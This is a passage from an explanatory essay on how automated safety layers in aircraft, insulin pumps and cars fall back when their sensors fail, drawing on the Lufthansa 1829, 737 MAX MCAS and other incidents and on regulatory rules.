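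The crew left out the test's own safeguard. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Airbus's manual for such flights requires a qualified test pilot, an altitude of at least 10,000 feet and a briefing on the expected minimum speeds, so that the crew can stop if the protection does not trigger. These pilots had no training for check flights. An air traffic controller had refused some of their manoeuvres, which disrupted their planned programme, and they fitted the test into the approach at about 3,000 feet without going over the speeds. Nobody stopped the test when the aircraft slowed below the correct minimum of 107 knots. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots, sensor 3, which still worked, triggered the stall warning.

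The captain applied full thrust and pushed the stick forward, in line with the technique for an approaching stall. But as the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. A working protection would have halted the trim. The control law then changed and the automatic trim stopped working, so the stabiliser stayed at full nose-up. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the pilots reacted to it. The thrust and trim raised the nose to 57°, and the aircraft lost nearly all its speed. It crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

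The investigators blamed the crash on the combination of the improvised test and the blocked sensors. The frozen vanes would probably not have brought down a flight that kept to normal speeds. They were fatal because the crew relied on the protection to end the manoeuvre. The investigators' recommendations included a study of how cockpits warn crews about changes of control law, and better training in controlling pitch near the stall.

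### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and no vote

The Airbus designs compared three sensors, though the comparison had gaps. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the stabiliser nose-down to compensate for the engines' tendency to pitch the nose up in some conditions. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one at a time and did not compare them. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that the aircraft had no safeguard against activation if that sensor failed, and that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS or on how to disable it.

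On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS was using gave a false high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots countered with the electric trim switches, which interrupted MCAS but also reset it. The reading was still high, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The same bad reading had other effects that made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so a faulty vane can also corrupt those displays. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) recounts that the bad reading also set off the stick shaker. The pilots therefore faced a continuous stall warning and doubtful instruments while the nose kept dropping, and nothing in the cockpit showed that the vane was the common source.

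Boeing had designed an "AOA DISAGREE" alert to appear when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ, but because of a software error it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and chose to wait nearly three years to fix it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*. It kept building aircraft with the faulty alert and did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines or pilots until after the Lion Air crash.

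A working alert could have helped mechanics between flights. Indonesian investigators found that because the alert never appeared, a crew that flew with the miscalibrated vane could not report it, which left the mechanics with less information for diagnosing the fault. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and pilots who did not know MCAS existed might not have connected the alert to it.

In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) treated the single sensor, the repeated commands, the amount of stabiliser movement and the missing alert as separate safety issues. Under the new design, the computers switch off MCAS and the wider speed-trim function it belongs to if the two vanes' readings disagree. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that this does little harm, because pilots can fly the aircraft without either function. The redesign also limits how much MCAS can do in total,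 which protects the aircraft if both readings are wrong but agree.

After the 2020 fix, a faulty vane could still disturb the airspeed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker. A US law gives airlines three years from the approval of the largest version, the 737 MAX 10, to retrofit their fleets with further changes at Boeing's expense. The main change, which Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* described as a third source of angle-of-attack data, consists by Boeing's account of five software monitors that check whether the two existing vanes behave as physics requires. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off and read near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high value and lose its heating current.

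If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and a message on the pilots' main displays shows whether it is the left or right one. The pilots also have a switch to silence the stick shaker, in case the monitors don't detect a fault.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records, found every angle-of-attack sensor failure in them, and concluded that the monitors would have caught each one. That is encouraging, but the test favours monitors whose designers already knew how vanes fail. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. It describes only three of the five monitors. A vane that works at take-off and freezes in the climb, like those on the Lufthansa flight, would pass both take-off checks, and it is unclear whether the two undescribed monitors would catch it.

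The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which triggers the requirements for the whole fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Under the FAA's (2025) timetable, newly built MAX aircraft will need the upgrade from October 2027, and no MAX may fly without it from October 2029. Until then, MAX aircraft already in service may keep flying with the 2020 design.

### Does rarity settle the matter?

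One reply is that such events are extremely rare and that the same protections prevent accidents. The claim of rarity is well supported for Qantas 72. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s in which this flaw had changed an aircraft's path. It judged that the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse, so the event counted as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The rate was within what the certification rules allow for hazardous events.

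A single event is weak evidence for a rate, though. If such events occur independently and at random, one in 28 million hours gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. The figure also covers only one flaw. Two vanes freezing together can also cause a false intervention, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often that happens. The BFU received airlines' own analyses of how often single sensors had stuck, but the methods differed and the BFU did not fully know them.

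New sources of bad data are also still being found in old designs. In November 2025, after an A320-family aircraft briefly pitched down without a command, EASA ordered urgent fixes to the flight-control computers. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reports that the suspected cause was data corrupted by intense solar radiation, which would mean the error arose inside the computers, not in a sensor.

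Good evidence shows that the protections help, but it is hard to count. On 20 July 2012, an Air France A321 was approaching Paris with its engines at idle and its automatic thrust off while both pilots looked outside for another aircraft. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records that the speed fell 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could select. The autopilot then disconnected and the protection took over. The pilot flying pulled back for about ten seconds to hold altitude, without realising the protection was active. The protection limited the angle of attack while the engines gained power, and the aircraft dipped only 160 feet below its assigned altitude of 4,000 feet.

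Without the protection, the same pull could have stalled the aircraft close to the ground. But a stall warning would probably have sounded, and the pilot might have pushed instead. Every claimed save involves a similar guess about what the crew would have done. Many saves also end with a normal landing and no investigation, whereas a false intervention that injures a hundred people gets a full report. Airbus's figure of 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents avoids some of these problems because it counts accidents from all causes, including any the protections cause. However, it cannot separate the effect of the protections from that of other improvements.

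The accident record therefore cannot give a ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused, but it does limit how much we can rely on such accidents being rare. In the Airbus events, it took an unusual pattern of faults for bad readings from one or two sensors to pass a check that compared three. MCAS made no such comparison, and its two crashes came within five months of each other.

The rarity of these failures and the accidents a protection has prevented are good reasons to keep it, but poor reasons to leave a known gap in its checks. After each of these failures, the manufacturers could repair the sensors or the checks and keep the function, so they did not have to choose between a flawed protection and none. Airbus kept its stall protection after Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, and Boeing kept MCAS.

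## What should a safety layer do when it can no longer trust its sensors?

A safety layer that rejects its own data in flight needs a fallback within seconds. Seven fallbacks are common, and each is safe only under certain conditions. The list below orders them roughly by how much they disrupt the system.

1. Hold the last good value. This works if the true value cannot change much during the hold. The layer also needs a sound test for accepting new data afterwards, which the 1.2-second hold on Qantas 72 lacked.
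2. Substitute an estimate from other measurements. The estimate needs a known margin of error, and whatever disabled the original sensor must not affect the estimate too.
3. Tighten the limits. If a speed reading may be wrong by 15 knots, an enforcer that normally keeps an aircraft above 130 knots can keep it above 145. This requires a reliable bound on the error and enough room inside the new limits. A condition that the FAA proposed for the Airbus A350, printed in the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2014), forbids sensor failures from narrowing a limit so far that the crew can no longer manoeuvre safely.
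4. Reduce what the supervised system may do. For example, an autopilot may keep flying level but no longer land the aircraft. The remaining functions must not depend on the lost data.
5. Warn without acting. Some Airbus aircraft that have lost their protection against steep banks now call out "bank, bank" beyond 45°, according to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*. A warning needs a sensor that still works and a person with time to respond.
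6. Hand over to a person. The person must be alert, must know what the automation has stopped doing, and must have some information that is better than the layer's.
7. Stop. The system needs a safe state that it can reach without the lost sensor.

### When is it still worth intervening?

A simple rule weighs the two kinds of error against each other. Let p be the probability of danger, given everything the layer can still measure. Intervening is worthwhile when

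p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

where C_miss is the cost of missing a real danger and C_false is the cost of a false intervention. In other words, a miss must cost more than (1 − p) ÷ p times as much as a false intervention.

Suppose danger is present in 1 of 10,000 cases, and the sensor detects it 99% of the time and raises a false alarm in 1 of 1,000 harmless cases. A million cases would then include 100 dangerous ones and produce 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Because about 9% of alarms are real, acting on them is justified only if a miss does about 10 times as much harm as a false intervention.

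If the sensor deteriorates and raises an alarm in 1 of 10 harmless cases, the 99 real alarms come with about 100,000 false ones. Acting on an alarm is then justified only if a miss is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The sensor still detects 99% of dangers, so a designer who checked only for misses would not notice the deterioration. If the sensor fails completely, the layer can rely only on the base rate of 1 in 10,000, and a miss must be about 10,000 times as bad to justify acting.

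With more than two options, the layer can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. As an invented example, suppose a false intervention causes a loss of 1, a miss causes a loss of 100, and a false warning causes a loss of 0.01. Suppose also that people respond to half of the true warnings in time. The table gives the expected loss of each response to an alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Do nothing | Warn | Intervene |
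|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Intervening is by far the best response when the sensor is healthy, but the worst when it is degraded. With the degraded sensor, a warning is slightly better than doing nothing. This is the argument for switching the safety layer from enforcing to monitoring when its data gets worse.

The calculation assumes that an intervention always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, a miss has to do twice as much harm to justify it. The calculation also assumes that danger is no more common when the sensor is faulty, but often it is. Ice that blocks an aircraft's probes can also disconnect the autopilot and confuse the crew, as on Air France 447. If the fault makes danger 100 times as likely, raising it to 1 case in 100, the required ratio with the degraded sensor drops from about 1,000 back to 10. A designer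 who uses the everyday base rate could therefore make the layer withdraw when danger is more likely than usual.

### Voting after a sensor is lost

Redundant sensors can keep both error rates low. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one, and the sensors err independently. A two-of-three vote fails only if at least two sensors are wrong:

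3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

This figure applies to both misses and false interventions. If one sensor then fails and the layer rejects it, designers can let either remaining sensor trigger the intervention (one-of-two) or require both to agree (two-of-two).

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
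| One-of-two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two-of-two | 2% | 0.01% |

The two arrangements differ only when the sensors disagree. In this example the two kinds of error are equally likely, so conflicting readings cancel out and the probability of danger returns to the base rate. If that is 1 in 10,000, one-of-two is the better choice only when a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a false intervention. A chemical reactor might meet that condition if a miss means an explosion and a false trip means a few hours of lost production. A nose-down push close to the ground does not, because a false push can also destroy the aircraft. This supports the two-of-two logic of stick pushers and the revised MCAS.

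These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors have a common cause, such as ice or a calibration mistake that affects every sensor. Each sensor is still wrong about 1% of the time, but in 0.1% of cases they are all wrong together, and no vote can correct them. The error rate for two-of-three voting rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and the miss rate for one-of-two rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Adding more sensors of the same type could not bring either rate below 0.1%.

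Such causes can be hard to foresee. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for an American pilots' union, mentions lightning strikes that welded both angle-of-attack vanes on an aircraft and led to false stall warnings. To get below the 0.1%, designers need a measurement that the same cause is unlikely to affect.

### Airbus's backup speed

When ice blocks the pitot probes, an Airbus may still be able to estimate its airspeed from its angle of attack. The simplified lift model used earlier for the stall-protection speed gives

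V = k × √(n × W ÷ α)

where W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load factor (lift divided by weight, which is 1 in steady level flight), α is the angle of attack, measured as before, and k is a constant for the wing. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots with α at 5°. If α rises to 6° at the same weight, the speed must have dropped to 250 × √(5 ÷ 6), or 228 knots. An error of 5% in the weight changes the result by only about 6 knots, but a vane that reads half a degree too high makes it about 12 knots too low.

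Before Airbus introduced the Back Up Speed Scale, crews with unreliable airspeed used printed tables of pitch and thrust settings for the aircraft's weight, altitude and configuration. Barthe (2007) writes in Airbus's safety magazine that the scale replaces these tables and reduces the crew's workload. It was standard on the A380 and optional on the A320, A330 and A340. FlightGlobal quotes an Airbus training executive as saying that the scale originated from cases where A330s and A340s could not isolate the faulty air data. Altitude on the backup display comes from GPS and, close to the ground, from a radio altimeter.

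The early version showed coloured bands instead of a number, and the pilot kept the speed in the green one. Crews could use it only below 25,000 feet, so they could not have used it when Air France 447 lost its speeds at about 35,000 feet. Pilots also had to give up the normal data to display it. *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC*, a forum post that appears to reproduce an Airbus procedure, tells pilots to switch off all three air-data units to display the scale, and to keep one on at higher altitudes so that the scale does not appear.

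The newer Digital Back-Up Speed shows speed as a number, and Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) describes it as available throughout the range of flight conditions. It is accurate to within 15 knots, so the display puts a line through the last digit. Pilots switch it on and off with a button. Most pitot icing is temporary, so they can return to the normal speed reading, which is more accurate, once it recovers.

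The estimate also allows the autopilot to lose functions in stages. Before the upgrade, the autopilot and automatic thrust needed two independent airspeeds that agreed, and disconnected without them. Airbus describes what they can do afterwards:

| Air data still available | What the automation can do |
|---|---|
| One air-data unit | Keep flying, but not land automatically |
| Backup speed only | Follow targets that the crew selects, but not land automatically |
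| None | Hold level flight and heading with flaps and landing gear retracted |

In the last case, the automatic thrust aims for the middle of the safe speed range, which leaves the most room for error in both directions. The crew has time to work out what has failed while the aircraft flies level. The older design handed them the controls just as they lost their speed readings.

A related upgrade replaces a lost protection with a cruder one. In alternate law, with flaps and landing gear retracted, the computers now limit how far the pilot can raise the nose above the horizon. Inertial instruments can measure this pitch angle without air data. Pitch is a poor substitute for angle of attack, because an aircraft with its nose 10° above the horizon that is falling along a path 30° below it has an angle of attack of about 40°. Still, the limit makes it harder to reach such a high angle of attack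 by pulling back too far.

The vanes are the weak point of the backup speed. If they freeze in level flight, the α in the formula stays constant, and so does the calculated speed, even as the aircraft slows towards a stall. Comparing that speed with the pitot probes' readings would reveal the discrepancy, unless ice has blocked the probes too.

Airbus provides the software free of charge and considers self-study or aided instruction sufficient training. Its article gives no results on how well crews fly with the backup speed. The 2026 Airbus leaflet gives figures of 31% for the A320 and 11% for the A330, apparently the share of each fleet that has the upgrade, and lists the A380 version as in development. Pilots who move between aircraft with and without the upgrade may therefore have different fallbacks for the same failure.

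### Insulin pumps without glucose readings

Automated insulin pumps also fall back in stages, but over minutes and hours. People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background (basal) dose of insulin and extra doses for meals. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose, and too little can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the dose. The algorithm is mainly a controller, but it also acts as an envelope enforcer when it suspends insulin to prevent hypoglycaemia.

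Anandhakrishnan and Hussain (2024) explain in *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* that walls, other wireless devices, flat batteries and the wearer's own body can interrupt the signal from a glucose monitor to an insulin pump. They consider a significant change in glucose unlikely in the 5 to 12 minutes between transmissions, so a pump can safely ignore a missed reading. After a longer gap, the pump needs other information to set the dose.

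A comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes-care specialists, shows that manufacturers have chosen different sources. The table adds details from Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* and MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*.

| System | First response to lost readings | If the loss continues |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Automation continues for up to 20 minutes | The user's preset basal rate, up to 3 units an hour |
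| twiist | Automation continues for at least 15 minutes | The user's preset basal rate, within a further 30 minutes |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, a basal rate set by the algorithm without regard to current glucose | The same rate until readings return |
| MiniMed 780G | A basal rate calculated from past doses | After four hours, the user's preset rate |
| iLet | Automation continues with fingerstick readings that the user enters | After 72 hours, no insulin until the sensor reconnects |

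The iLet has no preset rate to use, so it eventually stops delivering insulin. For someone with type 1 diabetes, this is safe only if they have another supply of insulin. ADCES calls a backup plan vital, and the pump displays recent doses that can help the user plan injections.

A preset dose can also be wrong when it starts. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) pooled trials in which 40 adults and adolescents used an early system at home. Two adults had severe hypoglycaemia about an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted the automation. In both cases, the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose. If the pump then resumed its usual rate, as such systems generally do, the fallback cancelled a suspension that was protecting the patient.

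The fallback may not have been the main cause. Thabit and colleagues point to exercise earlier in the day in one case and an accidental extra dose during an equipment change in the other. Both people recovered. Automation reduced the median share of the night with low glucose from 2.9% to 1.9%, even though it was interrupted about once every five nights. Still, the two cases are a good reason to make the fallback depend on what the layer was doing when it lost its data. For example, a pump that had suspended insulin because of low glucose could keep it off for a limited time and wake the user.

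A simpler protection can sometimes keep working when the main algorithm is cut off. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin delivery*, the protocol for a later trial, describes a pump with its own low-glucose cut-off. If the pump loses contact with the algorithm but still receives glucose readings, it can suspend insulin by itself. This does not help if the sensor has failed.

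Preset insulin rates can become outdated because many users rarely depend on them. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) warns that a badly set rate can expose people to persistently high or low glucose when automation fails. The MiniMed 780G partly checks for this in advance by showing a message when the preset pattern would deliver more insulin than the user typically needs. Other safety layers could also test their fallback while the main sensor still works.

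Many people found the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's 670G, hard to live with. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 users in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*. After a year, 26 had stopped using the automation, and 16 of them gave sensor problems as a reason. According to Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, an earlier version of the company's fallback ran at a constant rate for at most 90 minutes before the pump switched to manual mode. The pump could also require a fingerstick test when the algorithm had stayed at its minimum dose for two and a half hours or its maximum for four. This is a sensible check for an inaccurate sensor, but it adds to the user's work.

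Newer systems have done better. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that trial participants spent over 94% of their time in automation and left it 1.2 times a week on average. About a quarter of these exits happened at night, when a user is least able to take over. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, including 0.4 a week that the system triggered. These figures don't measure the harm the exits caused, and data from current users can miss people who gave up early.

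Fallbacks that start when readings stop also don't protect against false readings that look plausible. In *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* (2026), a woman describes repeated "urgently low" alerts that did not match how she felt. A fingerstick test showed a glucose level of 400 mg/dL, which is dangerously high. She had a second source of information, but someone asleep could not have used it.

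### Should the operator be able to override the layer?

Designers also disagree about who should have the final say when the layer may be wrong. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the protection is active. Boeing's 777 uses soft limits. The controls become heavier and warnings appear, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall or overstress the aircraft.

Rogers argues that designers cannot foresee every situation, so pilots need an override. In 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed over the water. Its computers allowed reverse thrust only with enough weight on both main wheels, so the pilots could not use it at first, and the aircraft ran out of runway. The weight sensors may have worked as designed, but they were a poor guide to whether the aircraft had landed. Airbus later let the speed brakes extend slightly when one wheel carried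 weight. This pressed the aircraft onto the runway and helped the other sensor register the landing, but the pilots still had no override.

Early stick pushers are a closer parallel to Lufthansa 1829. Some had no off switch, and Rogers describes crews who had to pull back hard and continuously against a faulty pusher. Later aircraft had a switch, which on the Embraer 145 was a button on the control yoke.

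The case for hard limits is that pilots make mistakes too, and a firm limit lets them react without hesitation. Rogers's committee compared an Airbus A330 with a Boeing 777 in simulated escapes from terrain. Pilots reached the target manoeuvre faster and more consistently in the A330, because they could pull the stick fully back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits, but acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement about situations designers might not foresee. The tests compared the designs under normal conditions, so they give little guidance on which is safer with faulty sensors.

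Regulators have not settled whether pilots should be able to override a safety layer's limits. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new aircraft, accepts either hard limits, which the crew cannot override, or soft limits, which it can. In 2023 the FAA set conditions for the Dassault Falcon 6X, a business jet with a hard angle-of-attack limit. An advisory group told the FAA in 2017 that regulators had approved such protections under separate conditions for each design and had not harmonised the content of those conditions.

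A soft limit only partly protects against bad data because it relies on the same sensors. A faulty vane can still make the controls heavy and set off warnings at the wrong time. An override helps only if the crew recognises that the layer is at fault, which was hard for the 737 MAX pilots.

While the sensors work, false interventions are very rare and pilot errors are more common, which favours a hard limit. When the sensors disagree, the safety layer's error rate can rise a thousandfold, so it should reduce or give up its authority, as Airbus aircraft already do when they change to alternate law. The layer can't do this if it fails to detect the fault, such as two vanes frozen at the same angle. Only a person can then remove the limit, and the Lufthansa crew took 55 minutes to find the right unit to switch off.

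Rogers suggests combining hard limits with an "instinctive cut-out" switch. The switch would let a crew remove a false limit in seconds, without first working out which sensor had failed. But a crew could also use it to disable a correct protection. Pilots sometimes disbelieve true warnings, as the Australian stall-warning reports suggest. The 777 has a guarded overhead switch that disconnects its main flight computers. A similar guard on the cut-out switch would make hasty use less likely, though the switch would take a second or two longer to operate.

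## How do cars limp home, and when is it safe to slow down or stop?

Unlike an airliner, a car can usually slow down when its sensing fails, and it can often stop. A simple version of this is limp-home mode, in which the engine keeps running at reduced power after a fault. A Mercedes workshop text, reproduced in Operation CHARM's *Engine Limp-Home Mode, Function*, says the mode is meant to allow secure further driving when individual parts of the engine control fail. An automated car whose cameras lose range in fog can also slow down to stay safe, but only if its software notices the loss. Stopping has its own dangers, which depend on where the car stops and what is around it.

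### The electronic accelerator

In older cars, a cable connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the flap that controls how much air enters the engine. In newer cars, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer moves the throttle with an electric motor. A false pedal reading could therefore make the car accelerate by itself.

To guard against this, the pedal has two sensors, often with different scales. Commonly, the first sends twice the voltage of the second, for example 2.4 volts and 1.2 volts at the same pedal position. The computer doubles the second value and compares it with the first. If the two signal wires touch, they carry the same voltage, so the values no longer match. If the scales were identical, the short circuit would produce two wrong readings that agree.

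If the readings disagree, the computer may not need to know which is wrong. It can use the lower one, because too much power is more dangerous than too little. The brake pedal is a further check, since a driver who is braking rarely wants engine power.

Volkswagen's early electronic accelerators reduced power in two stages. If one pedal sensor failed, the engine still responded to the pedal, but slowly, and it returned to idle when the driver braked. If both failed, the pedal had no effect and the engine ran at a raised idle of about 1,500 revolutions a minute, fast enough for the car to crawl off the road. The throttle flap also has two position sensors. On one BMW system, the computer uses the second when the first fails, and switches off the electronic throttle if both fail. In typical designs, a spring then holds the flap slightly open, so the engine gets enough air to keep running.

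A working group of German carmakers standardised the monitoring of such systems as the E-Gas concept, which has three levels:

1. Level 1 runs the engine. It turns the pedal position into a torque (turning force) and checks the sensors and motors for faults.
2. Level 2 separately calculates how much torque the pedal position permits and compares this with an estimate of what the engine is producing. If the engine produces too much for too long, level 2 cuts the power.
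3. Level 3 checks the computer that runs the first two. A separate monitoring chip sends it test questions, and if the answers are wrong or late, the chip can shut off the throttle motor's power.

Level 2 is an envelope enforcer, and level 3 checks whether the computer can still run it. Neither helps if engineers set the permitted torque wrongly. Mauser and Thurner's *Electric Throttle Control* describes a related design with two processors that test each other. Its analysis assumes that the software is correct and considers only hardware faults that could corrupt it. The checks also have to be switched on. In a manual for its racing customers, Bosch Motorsport warns that it cannot ensure safety unless the customer activates every relevant diagnosis and sets it correctly.

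Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, manufacturers must specify a "warning and degradation strategy". This sets out how the car alerts the driver to a reduced function and how it keeps providing that function until it reaches a safe state. The manufacturer must work out how long the system has to handle a fault before the fault becomes dangerous. If the car cannot reach a safe state in that time, the manufacturer must define an emergency mode that operates until it can. If the strategy relies on the driver, the manufacturer must state what the driver has to do and provide the controls for doing it. For a failed pedal sensor, the strategy might be to light a warning lamp and limit power while the driver takes the car to a garage.

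The standard covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers limits such as low sun blinding a camera that is working correctly. Texas Instruments (2022) considers the E-Gas architecture suitable for uses other than engines, provided that its diagnosis and timing fit the new application. That condition is harder to meet for a camera system, because an engine computer can calculate how much torque a pedal position permits, but a camera system can't calculate how many pedestrians should be in view.

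### How lower speed makes up for poorer sensing

A car can avoid a stationary obstacle if it can stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect one. The stopping distance *d* is

d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance travelled during the delay, and the second is the distance travelled while braking. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

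v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table assumes a delay of one second. It uses 6 m/s² for firm braking on a dry road and 3 m/s² for braking on a slippery one.

| Reliable sensing range | Highest safe speed, dry | Highest safe speed, slippery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 78 km/h |
| 40 m | 60 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 15 m | 31 km/h | 25 km/h |

A car whose sensing range falls by 60%, from 100 to 40 metres, therefore has to slow by only about 43%. Slowing down in effect tightens the enforcer's limits to match the information it still has.

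If the software does not detect the loss, the car keeps going at 105 km/h with a sensing range of 40 metres. It covers 29 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 11 metres for braking. Even though the emergency braking works as designed, the car hits the obstacle at about 97 km/h.

Slowing from 105 to 60 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² takes about four seconds and 95 metres, and for most of that distance the car is still going too fast for its sensing range. It should therefore start slowing as visibility begins to fall, rather than waiting for visibility to reach a fixed minimum.

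The calculation also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle within their range. Driving slower gives a detector more frames to recognise a pedestrian, but it does not help much if the detector keeps misclassifying the pedestrian as a statue. The car also needs a longer sensing range for oncoming traffic, because the other vehicle is moving towards it.

### What UN rules require when range falls

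*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this reasoning to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. A manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect a road user. The minimum is 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 m/s². After subtracting the braking distance, the remaining distance allows a delay before braking of about one second at 60 km/h and about half a second at the two higher speeds.

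When detection range or grip falls, the system must reduce its maximum speed so that it can still stop for a stationary vehicle. It must also check its range continuously. The regulation suggests testing whether the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance since the car started. Passing this test is useful evidence that a camera is clean and properly aligned at the start of a trip, but it doesn't reveal fog that appears an hour later.

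For conditions that shorten the range, the regulation lists possible responses, including slowing down, refusing to switch on and returning control to the driver. If the system asks the driver to take over, events follow a fixed order:

- The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and makes it more insistent within four seconds.
- The system keeps driving meanwhile, and may slow down.
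- If the driver has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal.
- The car brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to drive a long way on sensing that may no longer be adequate. It may begin the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, but the failure of one sensor does not count as severe by itself, so manufacturers need enough redundancy to get through the handover. Emergency braking must also stay on after the driver takes over, although it may be of little use if it relies on the same blinded camera.

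The manoeuvre ends in a "minimal risk condition". *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that its form depends on where the vehicle operates and what has gone wrong. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available in the circumstances, which may still be high. Regulation 157 reflects this by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the shoulder.

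In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This gives manufacturers more freedom to choose a fallback and makes regulators more dependent on manufacturers' reports.

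Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a vehicle in what the new rules call a "mitigated risk condition" should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder or in a nearby parking spot. The rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or where it should end up. The engineering body SAE noted in *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft reporting rules, that manufacturers therefore have to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. Regulators could therefore miss the cases that would show whether stopping was safe.

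UN Regulation No. 185, which applies to countries that approve vehicles under the UN system, is probably not yet in force. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving expected it to take effect within about a month of adoption. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) was still circulating the text as a draft, and the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object, which suggests early 2027. The United States and China take part through a separate agreement and must write their own rules. China published a mandatory standard on the same day that requires a car to stop itself if the person responsible for taking over does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

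### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is not an automated driving system in this sense because the driver must watch the road throughout. United Nations rules for such assistance systems allow for the system failing to recognise some environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. Tesla takes the same position about FSD in the United States, where the UN rules do not apply. A driver who relies on FSD may still need a warning when its cameras can no longer detect what is ahead.

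In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras' view. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began to investigate whether this software worked. In its first findings, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA counted nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The crashes killed one person and injured another.

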